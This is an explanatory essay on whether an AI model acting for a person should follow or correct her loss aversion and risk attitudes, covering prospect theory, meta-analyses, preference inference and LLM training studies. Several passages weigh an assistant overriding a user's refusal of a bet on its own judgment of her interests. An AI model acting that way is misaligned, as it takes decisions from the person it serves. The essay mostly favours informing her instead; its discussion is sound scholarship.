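# Should an assisting AI respect or correct a person's attitudes to risk and loss?

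## Risk aversion, loss aversion and probability weighting

A risk attitude is how a person weighs a better average result against a wider spread of possible results. Many people accept a lower average for a narrower spread. For example, they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, and they turn down bets that favour them. Some of the same people also buy lottery tickets. Economists and psychologists have studied such choices since the eighteenth century and still disagree about which of them are mistakes. Anyone who builds an assisting AI, which advises a person or makes choices for her, has to take a position on that disagreement.

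A friend offers a woman a bet on a fair coin. She wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, for an average gain of $25, but she refuses. Her AI assistant has access to her account and could accept the bet for her. Whether it should depends on why she refused. Theories of risky choice offer several different reasons for the same refusal.

### Expected utility and diminishing utility

Under expected utility theory, a rational person ranks options by the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of their outcomes. For an option with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that sum is

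EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the person's own utility function. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, a philosophical paper on correcting people's risky choices, describes this as the theory that most people in the field accept as an account of how one ought to choose. Its standing rests largely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They showed that a person's preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. One is transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Another is independence, which requires that her ranking of two options not depend on any part that the options share.

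The axioms don't fix the shape of u, which determines whether a person is risk averse. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, and economists have traditionally explained risk aversion this way (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*). Suppose the woman's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, and she owns $200. If she refuses the bet, she keeps a utility of ln 200, about 5.298. If she accepts, she ends with $350 or $100, with utilities of 5.858 and 4.605, so her average utility is 5.232. Losing $100 would lower her utility more than winning $150 would raise it, so refusing is better by her own standards.

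If she has $10,000, the same function favours the bet by a small margin. With logarithmic utility, she should accept whenever (W + 150)(W − 100) is greater than W², where W is her wealth, which is true for any W above $300. Diminishing utility alone therefore makes it hard to explain why a woman with ordinary savings would turn the bet down, at least with a function of this shape.

### The reference point, losses and weighted probabilities

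The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman thought people's responses to gains and losses differed far too much for that kind of explanation. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman 1992) set out cumulative prospect theory, a revision of their 1979 theory. They offered it as a description of how people do choose, and it departs from expected utility theory in three places.

People count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and attend much less to their total wealth. In one comparison from the 1992 experiment, subjects considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, then named the prize that would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning that prize equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so they wanted to win $62 more to make up for a possible loss that was $30 larger. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70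 to every fixed amount, which turned all the losses into gains. The subjects now asked for only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for the same $30 drop in the worse one. Removing the losses could explain this change, since a $70 difference in wealth could hardly have that effect on anyone's utility for money.

Loss aversion is the extra weight that a loss carries over an equal gain. In the theory a factor λ (lambda) multiplies losses:

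v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

When α and β are below 1, each further dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the last. The person's basic utility is the function without λ, which is x^α for gains and −(−x)^β for losses.

The third departure is probability weighting: an outcome can have more or less influence on a choice than its probability warrants. Tversky and Kahneman used the curve

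w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

for gains, and a curve w⁻ of the same form for losses, with δ in place of γ. For a bet with one gain and one loss, the total value is w⁺(p) times the value of the gain plus w⁻(1 − p) times the value of the loss.

For bets with more outcomes, the theory calculates weights from cumulative probabilities, which is why it has "cumulative" in its name. The weight on a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. Suppose a die pays its number in dollars when it lands even and costs its number when it lands odd. The chance of winning at least $4 is 1/3 and the chance of winning more than $4 is 1/6, so the $4 prize gets the weight w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6). Losses are weighted the same way, using the chances of doing at least that badly and of doing strictly worse. The 1979 version transformed each probability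 separately, so without a special fix it could rank one gamble above another that was plainly better.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who compared gambles with series of sure amounts over three sessions. The medians were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With that γ, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance about 0.42, and a 99% chance about 0.91. The raw answers show the same pattern. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $400 at $12, three times its average result, and a 99% chance of winning $200 at $188, $10 less than its average. A 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as a sure loss of $14. Someone with these weights buys both lottery tickets and insurance because they overweight small chances of gains and losses.

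A single score for "risk tolerance" would describe these 25 students badly, because 22 of them showed the whole fourfold pattern. They sought risk when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided it when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from the weak correlations between the different kinds of gamble that there was no general trait of risk aversion.

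The coin bet can be worked out by hand if we leave out probability weighting and make basic utility linear, so that every dollar counts the same. With λ = 2.25, the chance of winning adds 0.5 × 150 = 75 and the chance of losing subtracts 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = 112.5, for a total of −37.5, so she refuses. The full model with all five medians gives about −24, so she still refuses. In the simple version, λ = 1.5 is the threshold above which people refuse the bet. The median student would have needed a prize of about $202 to risk $100 on a coin toss, so the woman's refusal would have been quite ordinary in that group.

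### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to expected utility theory as a description of behaviour. It is a pair of choices in which nobody can lose anything, so loss aversion plays no part in it. The table gives Allais's probabilities with the prizes that Tversky and Kahneman used in a later test of the same idea.

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
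|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: option A | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| First choice: option B | $25,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Second choice: option C | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Second choice: option D | $0 | $75,000 | $0 |

Many people take the certain $25,000 in the first choice and the gamble on $75,000 in the second, that is, A and D. Set the utility of $0 at zero, and the two preferences require:

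A over B: u(25,000) > 0.89u(25,000) + 0.10u(75,000), and so 0.11u(25,000) > 0.10u(75,000)

D over C: 0.10u(75,000) > 0.11u(25,000)

The two lines contradict each other whatever the utility function, so diminishing utility cannot explain the pattern. The pattern violates the independence axiom. Within each choice, the two options have the same outcome in the 89% column, so a person who satisfies the axiom would ignore that column.

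Professional experience with money does not seem to prevent this pattern. Tversky and Kahneman gave a version of the two problems to 156 money managers at a workshop, in which the outcomes depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index instead of stated probabilities. In the first problem, 68% chose the sure $25,000, in the second, 77% chose the gamble on $75,000, and 53% made both choices.

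Probability weighting allows this pattern because it gives so much weight to the last step to certainty. With the 1992 median for γ, the difference in weight between a 99% chance and certainty is about 0.088, while the difference between 10% and 11% is about 0.009. However, the median parameters, with an exponent of 0.88, predict both A and D only if the larger prize is less than about 1.55 times the smaller. A person who makes both choices at $25,000 and $75,000 must therefore either value the extra $50,000 less than the median student would or weight probabilities more unevenly.

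### How well loss aversion has held up

The patterns reported in the original 1979 paper have replicated well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated its questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated 94% of the items, with somewhat smaller effects, and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts. They tested six effects, including the overweighting of small probabilities and the extra appeal of outcomes that are certain. Loss aversion was not one of the six, so the study cannot show whether the woman with the coin is typical.

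Meta-analyses provide this by pooling estimates from many studies. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The raw distribution is skewed to the right. In the working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported that its median was 1.69 and that 93.9% of the estimates were above 1. The mean and the median both exceed 1.5, so either one implies that the woman refuses.

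Other ways of pooling the evidence give smaller estimates of λ. Brown and colleagues report that Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) fitted a single model to the raw data of 17 articles and got an average of 1.31. At that value the coin bet is worth +9.5 and she should want it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis of the 607 estimates, which looked only at bets with gains and losses of equal size in no particular order. For those bets λ fell to 1.07, which is statistically hard to distinguish from no loss aversion. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, a replication record kept by the research project FORRT, reports that Zeif and Yechiam reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion in its original design, but found none for small sums in five studies with 2,001 people that used symmetric amounts and random order.

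The design of the questions accounts for part of the disagreement, but the choice of participants seems to account for more. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with real payments on representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they would accept bets that lose money on average. In one sample of 1,000, 60% took an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of 437 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. The 87 experts who forecast these results were nearly right about the students but wrongly expected the public to behave like them.

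Only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, so many of the loss-tolerant half were cautious about gains. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the questions earlier studies asked may explain part of their higher estimates of loss aversion. They cite a 2011 general-population study by von Gaudecker and colleagues, which reported a median λ of 2.38. None of its 56 lotteries had a negative average payoff, so subjects had no unfavourable bets to accept and could not show much loss tolerance. The roughly even split between loss-averse and loss-tolerant people seems the most important finding for an assistant that serves the general public, because it makes λ = 2.25 a poor guess for a user the assistant knows nothing about. Most students and people who score high on cognitive tests are loss averse, however.

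Probability weighting is the steadier result. Imai and colleagues pooled 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters from 166 papers and found that people respond to changes in probability at about 0.68 of full sensitivity. They expect almost any future study to find a value below 1 as well. But the method used to elicit choices predicted the estimates better than anything else they coded, which should not happen if the parameters measure fixed preferences. In an experiment by Ryan Oprea, which they also cite, the same pattern appeared in equally complex tasks that involved no risk, so some of what looks like a preference about risk may be difficulty with the calculations.

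Yechiam and Tarabeih gave research reports on loss aversion to GPT-4o and a Qwen model, both from 2024. The models' own loss aversion then rose and fell with the level reported, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias. An assistant's handling of losses could therefore come from what it has read and have nothing to do with the person it serves.

### What the assistant has to settle

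Suppose the assistant has good measurements for the woman with the coin: linear basic utility, a reference point at her present wealth, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting. It can then predict that she will refuse the bet, but it still has to decide whether to follow her preference. If her loss aversion is part of what she values, the bet is worth −37.5 to her and the assistant should decline it. If her loss aversion is an error, the bet is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25, and the assistant would serve her by accepting it, or at least by advising her to.

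Diminishing utility is the easy component, since expected utility theory already has a place for it. The others are in dispute. Thoma notes that some theorists regard a form of probability weighting as fully rational. One is Lara Buchak, whose theory lets a person give worse outcomes more weight than their probability. Thoma also notes that others think neither probability weighting nor loss aversion justifies interference. There may also be pure risk aversion, which remains even when each further dollar is worth as much to a person as the last. The question is which of her diminishing utility, reference point, loss aversion, probability weighting and any pure risk aversion should count when the assistant chooses for her.

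## Predicting a person's choices and inferring what she values

An assistant can use a model of risky choice to forecast what the woman with the coin will do, to help infer what she wants, or to set the objective it pursues for her. Tversky and Kahneman built cumulative prospect theory for forecasting. If a model with λ = 2.25 predicts every bet she refuses, it fully succeeds as a forecast, and sometimes that is all the assistant needs. For instance, to decide whether to offer her a bet, the assistant only has to predict whether she would accept it.

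Inferring what she values also requires judging whether λ is part of her values or distorts her choices. Even when her values are clear, someone must still decide what objective the assistant should have. An assistant might know that she would be glad to have the bet and still decline it, because she never gave the assistant permission to gamble with her money.

### Two people who refuse the same bets

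Suppose Ana and Bea make the same choice in every bet. Both refuse the coin bet, and both will risk $100 on a coin toss only if they could win more than $225. A model with linear basic utility, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting predicts both women's choices perfectly.

To Ana, a dollar lost matters 2.25 times as much as a dollar won. Bea cares only about how much money she ends up with, and every dollar counts the same to her. But when a bet includes a possible loss, the loss draws so much of her attention that she gives it 2.25 times the weight it has in her own values. By their own values, the coin bet is worth −37.5 to Ana and +25 to Bea.

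An assistant that declines such bets for both women costs Bea an average of $25 each time, or about $1,000 over 40 bets. One that accepts them for both exposes Ana to losses that the prizes do not make up for. Neither a more precise estimate of λ nor a longer record of their bets would help, since the two records are identical. Most real people are probably a mixture of the two.

### What choices leave open

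Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes how someone acts and infers her reward function, a numerical score for what she wants. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R contains her wants, and a "planner" p contains everything that turns wants into actions, including her biases. Her policy π is what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

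p(R) = π

Ana's reward function counts a lost dollar 2.25 times as much as a gained one, and her planner maximises that reward. Bea's reward function counts all dollars equally, but her planner inflates losses by the same factor of 2.25. Both combinations of reward function and planner produce the same policy, π, so Ana and Bea make the same choices.

The first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy π. The woman with the coin could therefore want nothing and refuse bets mechanically. She could be perfectly rational and value exactly the actions she takes, or perfectly anti-rational, with the opposite values and always choosing what serves them worst. More observation cannot rule out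 any of these, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows her whole policy. That policy includes what she would say as well as how she would bet, so her own account of herself needs interpreting too.

An assistant that guesses her reward function wrongly can serve her badly. Its regret is the difference between the best result possible under her true reward function and the result its policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Her behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

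The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R generates the policy for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs are about as simple as possible, because they consist of the policy plus a few short instructions. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer. Reversing that account, by changing the sign of R and having the planner aim for the worst result, adds almost no length. The argument is looser than the first theorem because program length depends on the programming language, and they concede that the claim is false in some contrived languages.

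No one designing an assistant would take the absurd pairs seriously, but Ana and Bea are harder to choose between because both are quite ordinary people. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't separate them either, since a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 adds about as much complexity to a reward function as to a planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which it cannot get from observation. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions. If the assistant assumes that people maximise what they value apart from random slips, it will count λ as a value and treat Bea as if she were Ana. It will count λ as an error, and treat Ana as if she were Bea, if it assumes that only final amounts of money matter. It could instead assume that people's considered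 statements about their bets are usually sincere. This seems better, because the two women can then give different answers and the assistant can treat them differently.

The assumption about random slips is widespread. In a common version, the probability that a person accepts a bet is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

where V is what the bet is worth to her compared with refusing, and β is how reliably she follows her values. Suppose β is 0.05 and Bea refuses the coin bet ten times. If losses and gains count equally for her, V is 25, and the chance of ten refusals is about 3 in 10 million. If λ = 2.25 belongs to her values, V is −37.5 and the chance is about 24%. The assistant will conclude with great confidence that Bea cares more about losses, which is false. The formula allows for occasional slips but not for the same slip every time.

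### Training models to copy risk attitudes

A language model may not share its user's attitudes to risk unless it is adjusted. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues found in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* that most of the models they tested were risk neutral. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to have particular attitudes to risk.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated pairs of lotteries by computer and used the formula above to simulate choices between them under six target utility functions. They then trained six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to make the same choices. One target was prospect theory's value function with the 1992 medians, and the others ranged from strong risk aversion to risk seeking.

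Training improved the models' accuracy, but showing them up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt did not. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the target's choice, the six models matched the prospect-theory target on 77% to 87% of new pairs. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the target's choice more probable relative to the other option, they matched it on 85% to 93%. Perfect knowledge of the target would have given 94.7%, because the target chooses partly at random. With four lotteries to choose from, the DPO models matched it 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 84% for perfect knowledge.

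The training carried over unevenly to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, models trained towards different utility functions differed most on financial risks and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life. An assistant that has learned how someone bets may therefore have learned little about how she would choose between medical treatments.

Wang and colleagues justify copying a user's attitudes to risk on the grounds that the model represents the user. They say the target should come from a survey of the person or company using the model, so that the model takes risks as that user would. However, a survey would give Ana and Bea the same target unless it also covered their reasons for refusing. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues surveyed nobody and used standard parameter values from the literature. When trained with DPO, the models also learned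 a risk-seeking target at least as well as the prospect-theory one. This suggests that developers could train a model on a corrected utility function for Bea just as easily, so the method's success is not a reason to prefer copying.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) started from descriptions of people instead of utility functions. A large model invented 400 personas, half men and half women, and two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, classified each as risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. Llama classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk averse. When the models compared gambles with sure amounts in the role of each persona, the difference between women and men almost disappeared. The average λ from Llama's choices was 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men, and from OLMo's it was about 1.03 for both.

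To bring the choices into line, Liu and colleagues gave each persona the label from the earlier classification. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer a statement that fitted the label over one that did not, such as a liking for safe investments over a love of risky bets. On new personas, λ moved in the intended direction. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, it rose from 0.32 to 0.55 in Llama and from 1.03 to 1.09 in OLMo. These values are still very low for cautious people. One persona was an accountant who avoids risk in every decision, yet the average parameters for her group imply that both trained models would accept the coin bet on her behalf. In the later conference paper of the same title, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) also tested putting examples in the prompt and reported that DPO improved the parameters for losses.

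Liu and colleagues call their aim "economic rationality", but they test whether a model's choices fit the persona. They defend the labels by citing research in which women and older people were more risk averse on average. The training used no real person's choices, so the models learned generalisations about groups. Even an accurate generalisation would be a weak reason to treat a particular woman as cautious, and the assistant could not use it to judge whether her caution was an error. The problem may extend to commercial systems. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) had GPT, Claude, Gemini and several open models score the investment risk appetite of user profiles that differed in attributes such as country and gender, and the scores varied significantly with those attributes.

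Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory for a different purpose in *KTO*, a method for training language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad. They argue that people judge a model's answers with the biases that prospect theory describes, and that training works better when it allows for this. The value of an answer during training is

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

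v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

Here r is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the original model. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the model's own answers. The S-shaped function σ replaces prospect theory's power function, and β controls how steep σ is. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs of answers, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

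That justification is practical and is not relevant to the coin bet. The gains and losses in KTO are changes in how probable an answer is, and the developer chooses the weights λ_D and λ_U. Neither weight measures how a user feels about losing money, and a model trained this way is not necessarily loss averse when it handles her savings.

### Prompting models to avoid "mistakes"

Other researchers have tried to remove the attitudes that prospect theory describes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 questions from psychology experiments. Six of the questions were about preferences, including one each on loss aversion, probability weighting and the way people's sensitivity falls as gains or losses grow. They asked each model every question 100 times and counted how often its answer was rational by the standard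 of expected utility theory.

They then added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by 4.3 percentage points. A sentence asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered that share by 3.9 points.

More detailed instructions did not make answers to the three prospect-theory questions reliably more rational. Bini and colleagues found no reliable change when they combined the rational-investor sentence with a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. In another version, they added a summary of the 1979 prospect theory paper and told the model to avoid "the mistakes described in prospect theory". Compared with the rational-investor sentence alone, rational answers fell by about 29 points and answers like those of most people rose by about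 20.

Bini and colleagues suspect that the models had too much information to handle. The models may also have copied what they read, as other models did in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment. In either case, a developer who wants to correct loss aversion can't assume that describing the bias to the assistant will remove it. Newer models may respond differently.

The case for correction in this study depends on its definition of rationality, which is stricter than expected utility theory. One question describes two scenarios. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between a total of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain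 amount in the first scenario and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the certain amount both times as rational. Expected utility theory also permits gambling both times, if the person's utility function favours risk.

The four-step procedure has the same restriction. The model applies a utility function with diminishing utility to total wealth, so the procedure treats λ as an error for every user. It also doesn't specify whose utility function the model should use. Correcting Bea's choices would require an estimate of her own basic utility, which prospect-theory debiasing is meant to provide.

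One can reasonably argue that the usual answers to the two-part question contain an error, because people choose differently even when the final amounts are identical. Ana's refusal of a single coin bet involves no such inconsistency, so anyone who calls it a mistake needs a different argument.

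## When a choice counts as a mistake

Economists have traditionally measured how well off people are by whether they get what they would choose. This is hard when a person's choices change with the way someone describes her options. Behavioural welfare economists have therefore proposed tests for when a choice is a poor guide to what is good for the chooser. An assistant could apply each test to the woman who refuses the coin bet.

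### Tests for a mistake

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed to keep treating choices as the measure of welfare and discard only those that are clearly mistaken. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes their method. The analyst records what a person chooses under different conditions, such as different arrangements of food on a counter, and removes the mistakes. If the remaining choices show that she never takes liquorice when chocolate is available, the method ranks chocolate as better for her. If she sometimes takes chocolate and sometimes bananas, depending on where they are, the method does not rank them.

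Bernheim defined a mistake more exactly in 2016. A person makes a mistake if her understanding of her options conflicts with the information available to her and she would have chosen differently without that error. The woman with the coin would meet both conditions if she refused only because she thought she could lose $1,000, when her friend had told her $100. The assistant should then correct her and ask again.

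Ordinary loss aversion passes this test. She knows the coin is fair and what she could win or lose, and she gives the loss more weight. If she refuses the bet however anyone describes it, refusing is better for her by Bernheim and Rangel's standard, and the assistant should decline. But she might accept when the assistant describes the same bet as an even chance of having $10,150 or $9,900 instead of her present $10,000. She would then have refused the bet under one description and accepted it under another, and the method doesn't determine what the assistant should do.

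Bea, whose attention is drawn to losses, is a harder case. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report that Bernheim and Rangel also treated choices as suspect when conditions impaired a person's ability to attend to or process information. Bea's refusal could be suspect on that ground, but it would probably pass the 2016 test because she describes the bet correctly.

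The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a broader test in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something in front, so Thaler and Sunstein say she should choose the arrangement she thinks best for the customers.

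Under those ideal conditions, Ana, whose loss aversion is part of her values, would still refuse the coin bet, while Bea would accept it. The test therefore gives the right answer for both women, but the assistant can apply it only if it already knows which of them it is helping.

Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed asymmetric paternalism in 2003 partly to deal with this kind of ignorance. Under their proposal, a policy should bring large benefits to people who make errors and impose little or no burden on people who do not. Accepting the bet automatically would fail this standard because it would harm Ana. Asking either woman to confirm her refusal, and mentioning the average gain of $25, would take Ana a few seconds and might lead Bea to accept. This seems a sensible precaution, but it still needs an account of what counts as an error. Infante and colleagues complain that Camerer and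 colleagues give even less guidance than Thaler and Sunstein on how to identify a person's interests.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues call the approach they criticise "preference purification". It treats inconsistent choices as errors, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those errors, and uses these preferences to measure her welfare.

They agree that some inconsistencies look irrational. Their main example of loss aversion is an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students received a coffee mug and named the price at which they would sell it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. At $5, a typical seller would therefore keep the mug and a typical chooser would take the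 cash. It is hard to argue that owning a mug for a few minutes is a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

The Allais choices have the same problem. Someone who picks A and D violates expected utility theory. She could satisfy it by switching to A and C or to B and D, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one change over the other.

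Defenders of purification must therefore say which choice is right, and they appeal to what the person would choose if she reasoned perfectly. This helps only if she would then make the same choice however the options were presented. Otherwise the cafeteria director would still not know which food to put in front. Infante and colleagues say that Thaler and Sunstein assume such consistency without defending it.

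To test it, they imagine Joe, who takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. "SuperReasoner" has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much enjoyment the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do his health, but he may still not know how much health the enjoyment is worth. If he doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, accepts that sound reasoning can leave some pairs of options unranked.

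If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up the preferences Joe lacks, perhaps arbitrarily, and we could hardly say Joe had them all along.

The remaining premise of purification is psychological. It is that each person has an inner agent with consistent wishes, which attention, emotion and habit distort before the person makes a choice. Infante and colleagues object that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and that nobody has identified a mental process that would produce complete and consistent preferences. Theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one do not identify such a process. The reflective system evolved later and may work mainly by supporting the automatic one, so there is no reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences on its own.

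They make a similar point about probability weighting. A person who has just heard that she has a 1% chance of winning a prize will say "1%" if asked what the chance is. She may choose as if it were larger, but that doesn't mean she has a false belief that an adviser could correct.

The critique undermines any argument that concludes from inconsistency alone that the loss-averse choice is the wrong one. An assistant can still correct many ordinary mistakes. Infante and colleagues mention customers who pay more than they need to because energy tariffs are complicated. The tariffs supply the same energy, so the cheaper one is better. The two options in the coin bet are harder to rank, because accepting pays more on average but refusing is safer.

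Purification may also be possible without an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that defenders of purification can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to a hidden reasoning process. This would answer the psychological objection. However, consistency requires only that the mug owners change one valuation or the other.

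The critique removes one reason for the assistant to accept the bet, that a more rational self inside the woman wants it. Infante and colleagues do allow a professional who has to act for a client to reconcile the client's inconsistent answers in a workable model, as long as the professional does not claim to have found the client's true preferences. An assistant could do the same, but if its model favoured the bet, it could not justify accepting by saying that it had corrected the woman's error.

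### Valuing opportunity

Robert Sugden proposes an opportunity criterion instead of ranking outcomes by what people prefer. Under this criterion, a person is better off whenever she gains an option and keeps all the ones she had. Nobody has to decide what she should choose or whether her choices are consistent.

As Thoma describes Sugden's 2018 book, this follows from a view about whom economists should advise. Welfare economists usually address a benevolent planner who wants to do what is best for people, whereas Sugden addresses the citizens themselves, each of whom must be able to see that a proposal is in their interest. Infante and colleagues add that people who know their choices depend on context might still want public officials to respect those choices, if they think of the officials as their agents. An AI assistant is more literally a person's agent, so the argument seems to suit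 it well.

On this view, the assistant should tell the woman about her friend's offer and let her decide. If it silently declined, she would be left with only her present wealth, and if it accepted for her, she would be left with only the bet, so either would reduce her options. A standing instruction to decline such bets would be different if she had given it herself and could withdraw it at any time.

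The criterion gives little guidance once Bea has asked the assistant to choose. It cannot compare an offer of this bet with an offer of another, because neither set of options contains the other. Nothing has gone wrong by this criterion if Bea receives every offer and refuses them all. Someone who thinks Bea is making a mistake will regard this as a serious omission.

### The desires behind a choice

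Thoma accepts much of the case against purification but thinks Sugden gives up too much. She argues that economists can still ask which option is better for someone by that person's own standards, if they stop equating those standards with a ranking of the options.

Her argument begins with an ambiguity about what a person's "latent" preferences are. They could be preferences already in the person's mind, but then everyone who makes the Allais choices is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. They could instead be what the person would want under ideal conditions, but those preferences may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who already knew all publicly available information might not want to read or learn anything. That would not show that reading is pointless for someone who knows very little.

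Thoma's solution is to start from desires about the features of the options. A customer in a cafeteria wants food to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and she ranks the snacks only when she has to choose. Her choice is mistaken when it serves these desires badly, but the desires are often too vague to determine a single correct trade-off. If she takes cake one day and fruit another, both choices may be acceptable. If she always chooses one snack over another, that is good evidence that it serves her desires better. This gives Bernheim and Rangel's method a justification that doesn't require an inner rational agent.

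The woman with the coin may want to have more money, not to end up with less than she has now, and to avoid the thought of having thrown away $100. If nothing determines how she should balance these desires, refusing the bet is one reasonable way to do it, and the assistant should decline it. Thoma puts a high burden of proof on anyone who wants to overrule a choice, and she remarks that clear evidence of a mistake is hard to get without talking to the person. Economists who evaluate a policy for millions of people can rarely do that, but an assistant can ask. If Bea answers that she cares only about how much money she ends up with, and cannot say why she keeps refusing, the assistant has some of the evidence that Thoma requires.

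Even then, the assistant might not be entitled to accept the bet for Bea. Doing so would be means paternalism, which is overriding a person's choice of means to serve her own ends, and Thoma admits that her account permits it. Many people think that respecting others' autonomy includes respecting their aims, even when those aims are bad for them. Thoma asks why it would not also include respecting their mistakes about how to achieve those aims. An assistant that took this concern seriously would tell Bea what it had noticed and leave the decision to her.

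### How much depends on the answer

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, do not try to settle whether loss aversion is an error. They treat that as a value judgement, give it a symbol, and calculate how the evaluation of a policy changes with it. In their model a person chooses an amount x of one good and spends the rest of her money, y, on other things. She acts to maximise

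U = u(x) + y + v(x, r)

where r is her reference point and v is an extra payoff that depends on how x compares with it. In the simplest version v is zero when x is at or above r, and −Λ(r − x) when x falls short, so each missing unit costs her an extra Λ. (The factor λ used earlier multiplies losses, while Λ is an amount added for each unit lost.) Her welfare is

U* = u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

The evaluator sets π to 1 if loss aversion is a genuine preference and to 0 if it is a bias. The person behaves the same way in both cases.

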